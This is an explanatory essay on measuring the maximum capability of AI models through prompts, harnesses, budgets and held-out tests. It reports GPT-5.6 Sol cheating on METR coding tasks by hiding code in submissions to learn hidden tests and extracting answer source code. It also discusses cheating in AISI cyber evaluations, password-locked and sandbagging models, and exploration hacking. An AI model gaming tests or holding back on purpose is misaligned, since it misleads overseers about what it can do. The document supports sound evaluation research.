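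Retained reasoning and compaction restore information that the first ARC-AGI-3 harness removed. They add no facts about the games, and Astra needed fewer tokens with them. The higher score is evidence that the model could already do more than the earlier test showed. The lower score is still accurate for a product that deletes the model's reasoning.

Planning steps and code tools can help a model work through a problem. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra the PRO-LONG harness, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check those predictions against what happened. The model discovered the rules itself, but its programs did much of the searching. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools.

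A harness can also contain all or much of the solution. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-designed harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score shows that the model could read the grid and send valid actions, but not that it could discover the rules, because the strategy in the harness worked only for the game its designers knew.

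A test on unfamiliar tasks is the best way to detect whether a harness contains knowledge of a particular task, as it is for the overfitted harnesses that automatic searches produced. Chollet's rule instead depends on where the harness came from and who can use it. This is easier to enforce but can miss a general feature that happens to suit one benchmark very well. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with Nvidia's harness. Without a description of the harness's contents or a test on new games, it is unclear whether the result reflects better memory, better tools or knowledge of the task.

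Finding the cause of a score change requires changing one component at a time while keeping the weights fixed. Product releases rarely allow this. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released Astra, so a programmer who then got better results in Codex could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new model.

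## Why the most a model can do is hard to establish

A comparison of prompts or harnesses covers only the settings that someone has tried, but the most a model can do also depends on the untried ones. Those matter because scores can differ greatly between settings. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 36 points higher in one reasonable harness than in another.

### What successes and failures prove

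Keep the model, the tasks and the scoring rule fixed. Let A be the set of permitted settings, each of which combines a prompt π, a harness h and a budget b. Let s(π, h, b) be the true score at a setting, meaning the average the model would reach over an unlimited supply of similar questions. The model's maximum capability is then

M = the highest value of s(π, h, b) among all the settings in A

A prompt used to test an ability must not supply that ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not.

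M is at least as high as the true score at any permitted setting, so a valid result at one setting gives a lower bound on M. Suppose a tester chooses a prompt in advance and the model scores 60% on 100 questions. The standard error is 4.9 points, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true score with that prompt, and therefore M, is at least 52%. Asking more questions with the same prompt would make the lower bound more precise, but it would never produce an upper bound because it gives no information about other prompts.

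Failures are weaker evidence. If 1% of reasonable prompts would succeed at a task, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 300 prompts it is 5%. A tester who sees n failures and no successes can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of reasonable prompts would work. But M depends on whether even one working prompt exists. If the model performs well only when the prompt contains a particular string of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion strings to try, and 300 random guesses will almost certainly miss it. A determined user may not have to guess at random, since prompt optimisers such as GEPA use earlier failures to write better prompts.

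Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. When AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its automated safety tests in 2025, it found quality problems, including refusals and faulty tool use.

### Why the best of fifty scores is too high

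Trying more prompts makes a tester less likely to miss a good one, but it also makes the highest score more likely to overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose fifty prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the tester scores each on a separate set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. Some prompts will get easier questions or luckier answers, and the highest of the fifty scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, or 61%. A tester who reports 61% as a lower bound on the model's best possible accuracy has set that bound 11 points too high.

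Using the same 100 questions for every prompt reduces the bias, because the luck of drawing easy or hard questions then affects all fifty scores alike. If the scores have correlation ρ, the luck that still differs between prompts has a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − ρ) points, or about 3.5 when ρ is 0.5. The table gives the expected highest score for different numbers of equally good prompts.

| Prompts tried | Separate questions | Same questions, ρ = 0.5 |
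|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 55% |
| 50 | 61% | 58% |
| 200 | 64% | 60% |

The bias is smaller when one prompt really is much better than the others, because it will usually win without luck.

Running the winning prompt on 100 new questions removes the bias, because the prompt's earlier luck does not carry over and its expected score is 50% again. Each new set of questions works only once, because a tester who sees a disappointing result and tries another prompt on the same questions has started selecting on those questions too.

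NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. The tester explores with two to five items, tunes the prompt and settings on about 70% to 80% of the rest, and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. It also recommends that testers record the settings they discarded, so readers can see how many alternatives the chosen settings outperformed.

The split makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. A quarter of a 200-question benchmark is 50 questions, so a score of 50% on that quarter has a standard error of 7 points. NAAIMES presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the benchmark.

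### When testers dispute a success

The lower-bound argument also requires the success to be genuine, which is sometimes hard to establish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day.

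In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness.

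The same set of runs can give very different results depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves two properly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two of the remaining five) if the tester discards the attempts where it cheated. Only the 70% figure would put its time horizon above 20 hours.

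Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task properly if the loophole had not existed. Counting it as a success credits the model with the wrong ability, although finding the loophole may be good evidence of skill at hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

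METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to review the report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The problem extends beyond one model or tester. A July 2026 AISI post reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. NAAIMES recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it, isolating the test environment and scanning transcripts for cheating. Fixing the loophole and rerunning the task gives better evidence than deciding how to count the old result. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats.

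### How much later work has added

The history of earlier models gives some idea of how far scores can rise after the first tests. Davidson and colleagues compared techniques from different fields by asking how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need C′ to reach the same score, then

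compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

In one example from school mathematics, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, fine-tuned as a verifier, chose one. This beat a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. The method therefore improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did, although the verifier also had to be trained and each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

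When there was no such direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Giving a verifier feedback on each step of a solution raised one test score by 8 points, while using 200 times as much training computation had raised it by 20. The estimated gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200 to the power 8/20, or about 8.

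This method is unreliable when extra training hardly improves the score, because even a small improvement then seems equivalent to a vast amount of computation. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting in mathematics, the formula gave 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high. They also point out that inventors may test their techniques where they work best, and that the gains from combined techniques probably do not multiply. The review is good evidence that early scores understated what later users could get from a model, but a gain measured on a 2022 model cannot establish how much a current one could still improve.

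In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 that probably shared the same initial training. The 195 tasks included programming, repairing servers, finding information and making rough estimates. In the simplest harness, the original GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded at about 5% of tasks, and the June 2023 release at about 30%. METR estimates that OpenAI's further training added 26 percentage points, roughly the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

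METR then tried to improve the June 2023 version by changing the prompts and adding better tools. In the most elaborate harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a separate model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Two publicly available harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so extra software did not help by itself.

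METR tentatively concluded that an agent's performance is hard to raise dramatically once its developer has trained the model well for such work. The comparison probably exaggerates OpenAI's contribution somewhat, because METR spent only a day or two finding prompts for the original model. It may also understate how much METR could have gained, since METR had limited access for fine-tuning and left many obvious techniques untried. The gap between harnesses for GPT-6 Astra is much larger, so 8 points is not a safe estimate of the remaining improvement for every model and task.

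### Models with a known hidden ability

Normally nobody knows M, so nobody can check whether an elicitation method reached it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities that they had already measured. They built password-locked models as follows:

1. They trained a strong model to do a task well.
2. They collected poor answers to the same kind of task from a much weaker model.
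3. They fine-tuned the strong model's original version to give good answers when a password was in the prompt and to imitate the weak model when it was not.
4. They tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

Researchers have trained models to perform poorly unless they see a password, so the score with the password serves as the known ceiling. In programming, for example, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write the sort of faulty program that a model with 1 billion parameters would write, unless it saw the password.

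On tasks that required long answers, such as mathematics and programming, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter contains much less information than a complete solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

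Poor demonstrations worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but did not reach its own full performance, however many answers they supplied. This seriously limits tests of very capable models, because people may not be able to demonstrate the best such models can do.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations, and it often recovered most of the ability. It failed when the locked model's visible behaviour was too poor. In mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward during training.

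These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is, because the researchers had trained the good behaviour shortly before hiding it behind a simple password. In a small artificial task, unlocking models that had learned the lock from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned it through fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also thought their models were unsuitable for testing prompts, because they had made no special effort to prevent a clever prompt from breaking the lock.

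In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested prompting on models that hide an ability unless given a password. They locked some of these models more strongly with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal states when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones. In code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. A test that relies on prompts can therefore reveal a hidden ability in one kind of task and miss one in another.

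In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance. This training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

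A higher score after fine-tuning does not by itself establish what a model can do with its weights unchanged, because fine-tuning may reveal an ability that some prompt could have reached or add one that no prompt could. Fine-tuning is the right test if users will be able to fine-tune the model. If users can only send prompts, a high score after fine-tuning suggests that the prompts tested may have missed something, but it is not a lower bound on M.

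### Models that hold back on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is harder to deal with than an unsuitable prompt because the failures depend on the testing itself. The calculation with 300 prompts assumes that the tester draws them from the same pool as later users. If a model answers badly whenever a prompt resembles a test, all 300 can fail even though most ordinary prompts would succeed, and another thousand test prompts would add almost no information.

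Testers cannot rely on a model's output to show that it has detected a test. NAAIMES warns that cues in the input may change a model's behavior even if the model writes nothing about them. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol but did not report that the model had deliberately underperformed.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses how a developer could argue that a model is not holding back. The evidence could be that the model is unable to plan how to hold back, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as expected. A model that held back on only a few important tasks would depart from the expected pattern of scores. If it held back on many, ordinary training would be more likely to remove the behaviour. These arguments are weaker for abilities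 that are hard to predict, such as evading a monitor, because nobody knows what score to expect.

Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging if the training tasks also provoke it. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, and trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back only on the task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training will never remove the behaviour. Dividing the tasks at random doesn't solve the problem when there are so few.

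Human demonstrations may also fail to show the model's best strategy. Redwood Research gives the example of AI agents that, on a set of research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it perform worse. With reinforcement learning, a model might avoid its best strategies during training so that the training never rewards them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests that people could counter this by telling the model which strategies to try, but people would have to think of the right ones.

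### Protocols, margins and repeated tests

The available remedies make a tester less likely to miss an ability, but none establishes the most a model can do. In July 2025, AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist for its own experiments. The protocol tells researchers to begin with a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test questions out of the development data. It also tells them to look for severe failures, make sure that tools work properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. Reporting negative results prevents other teams from repeating the same unsuccessful experiment.

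Researchers can use a checklist to catch known mistakes, such as a broken tool, but a better prompt may still exist after they complete every item. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. One researcher may therefore find a prompt that another would miss.

A safety margin is an allowance for later improvements. A developer that considers a model dangerous at a score of 50% might take precautions at 40%. A later gain of 8 points, like METR's in 2024, would fit within that margin, but a gain of 36 points would not. Past gains can inform the size of a margin but cannot guarantee that it is large enough, because it is a forecast of future work. A very wide margin would also restrict many harmless models.

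Davidson and colleagues describe a margin that Anthropic built into its 2023 policy, which the company has since rewritten. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. The low pass mark makes sense because a user who made ten independent attempts at a task with a 10% success rate would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

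A score that is still rising with the token budget is only a lower bound, so a researcher at METR proposed in July 2026 that testers report a single score only when the curve of score against spending is nearly flat. AISI is trying to identify the smallest budget at which a test becomes informative. It found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Even a flat curve shows only that more tokens do not help in that harness, and the model may score higher in a different one.

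Testers can also repeat their tests as prompting methods and harnesses improve. Redwood Research recommends treating a deployment as a series of short periods, each with fixed conditions, and testing again when the conditions change. This works if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can add restrictions after a worrying result. Retesting is much less useful after the weights are released, because the developer cannot take them back.

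### What rules require of a test

According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result has the cause the tester claims. If a test cuts off every long answer and the tester blames the model for the low score, the result lacks internal validity. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. A test without tools may lack external validity if real users will have tools. An evaluation could meet all three requirements and still underestimate the model if nobody has thought of a prompt that would raise its score.

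Developers' frameworks usually set thresholds at which they must take more precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a Critical level for AI systems that improve themselves. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that level, even though METR had no reliable time horizon for the model. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can therefore depend on general judgement as well as a measured score, particularly when the model's successes are disputed.

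### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can also underestimate a model when a published result omits the test conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations from January 2022 to April 2026. From 112,303 papers that matched their search terms, they kept 18,574 that evaluated language models. They measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

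The median gap was 10.45 points on the index, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers did not state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that state their dates may test newer models, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the tested models look more outdated than they were.

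The reporting problems do not depend on those estimates. Of the papers on reasoning models that the researchers could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. About 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. A reader might conclude that AI fails at medical diagnosis from a study of one small model with no reasoning, tools or web search.

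Only part of this gap concerns elicitation. Testing an old model instead of a new one changes the weights, while leaving reasoning or tools switched off may hide what the same weights can do. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the evaluations with better settings, so the audit cannot show how many conclusions would change. The newest models may also fail some of the tasks. To make such results easier to interpret, Gringras and Salahshoor propose 13 items that papers should report.

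### A bound for a particular user and budget

Testers often need to know M only for certain users. For example, they may need to know what a small criminal group could achieve in a month through a company's paid service. In that case, A includes only the prompts, harnesses and budgets within the group's reach. AISI distinguishes such users by their skill at elicitation, their subject knowledge and the computation they can afford. Subject knowledge matters because someone who cannot recognise a correct answer may not benefit from one.

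Redwood Research proposes testing with a red team, a group of people who act as dangerous users. If the team has more skill, time and computing power than the real dangerous users and still fails, those users will probably fail too. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors might outnumber all the likely lone attackers and be more skilled. Both sides can read the same published methods, so the team can keep up as long as it continues to test.

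A red team's failed attempts are also more informative when the user's attempts are limited. If the red team tries 3,000 different prompts and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such prompts would work. A user who writes the same kind of prompts and has 20 attempts would then have at most a 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, chance of succeeding at least once. With 5,000 attempts, that upper limit rises to over 99%, so the test provides almost no reassurance.

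This calculation fails if the user writes better prompts than the red team did, or if the model holds back during the test. Hiring enough capable people and giving them enough time can partly address the first problem. The second requires separate evidence, such as results from fine-tuning the model on tasks where it would have reason to hold back.

Anyone making this argument must also specify a user whom the red team can realistically outmatch. Redwood Research does not think any team could stand in for the whole community of people who improve openly available models. If a model's weights are public, its developer can still estimate what a particular group could do with it today, but cannot assume that the group will be limited to today's methods next year.
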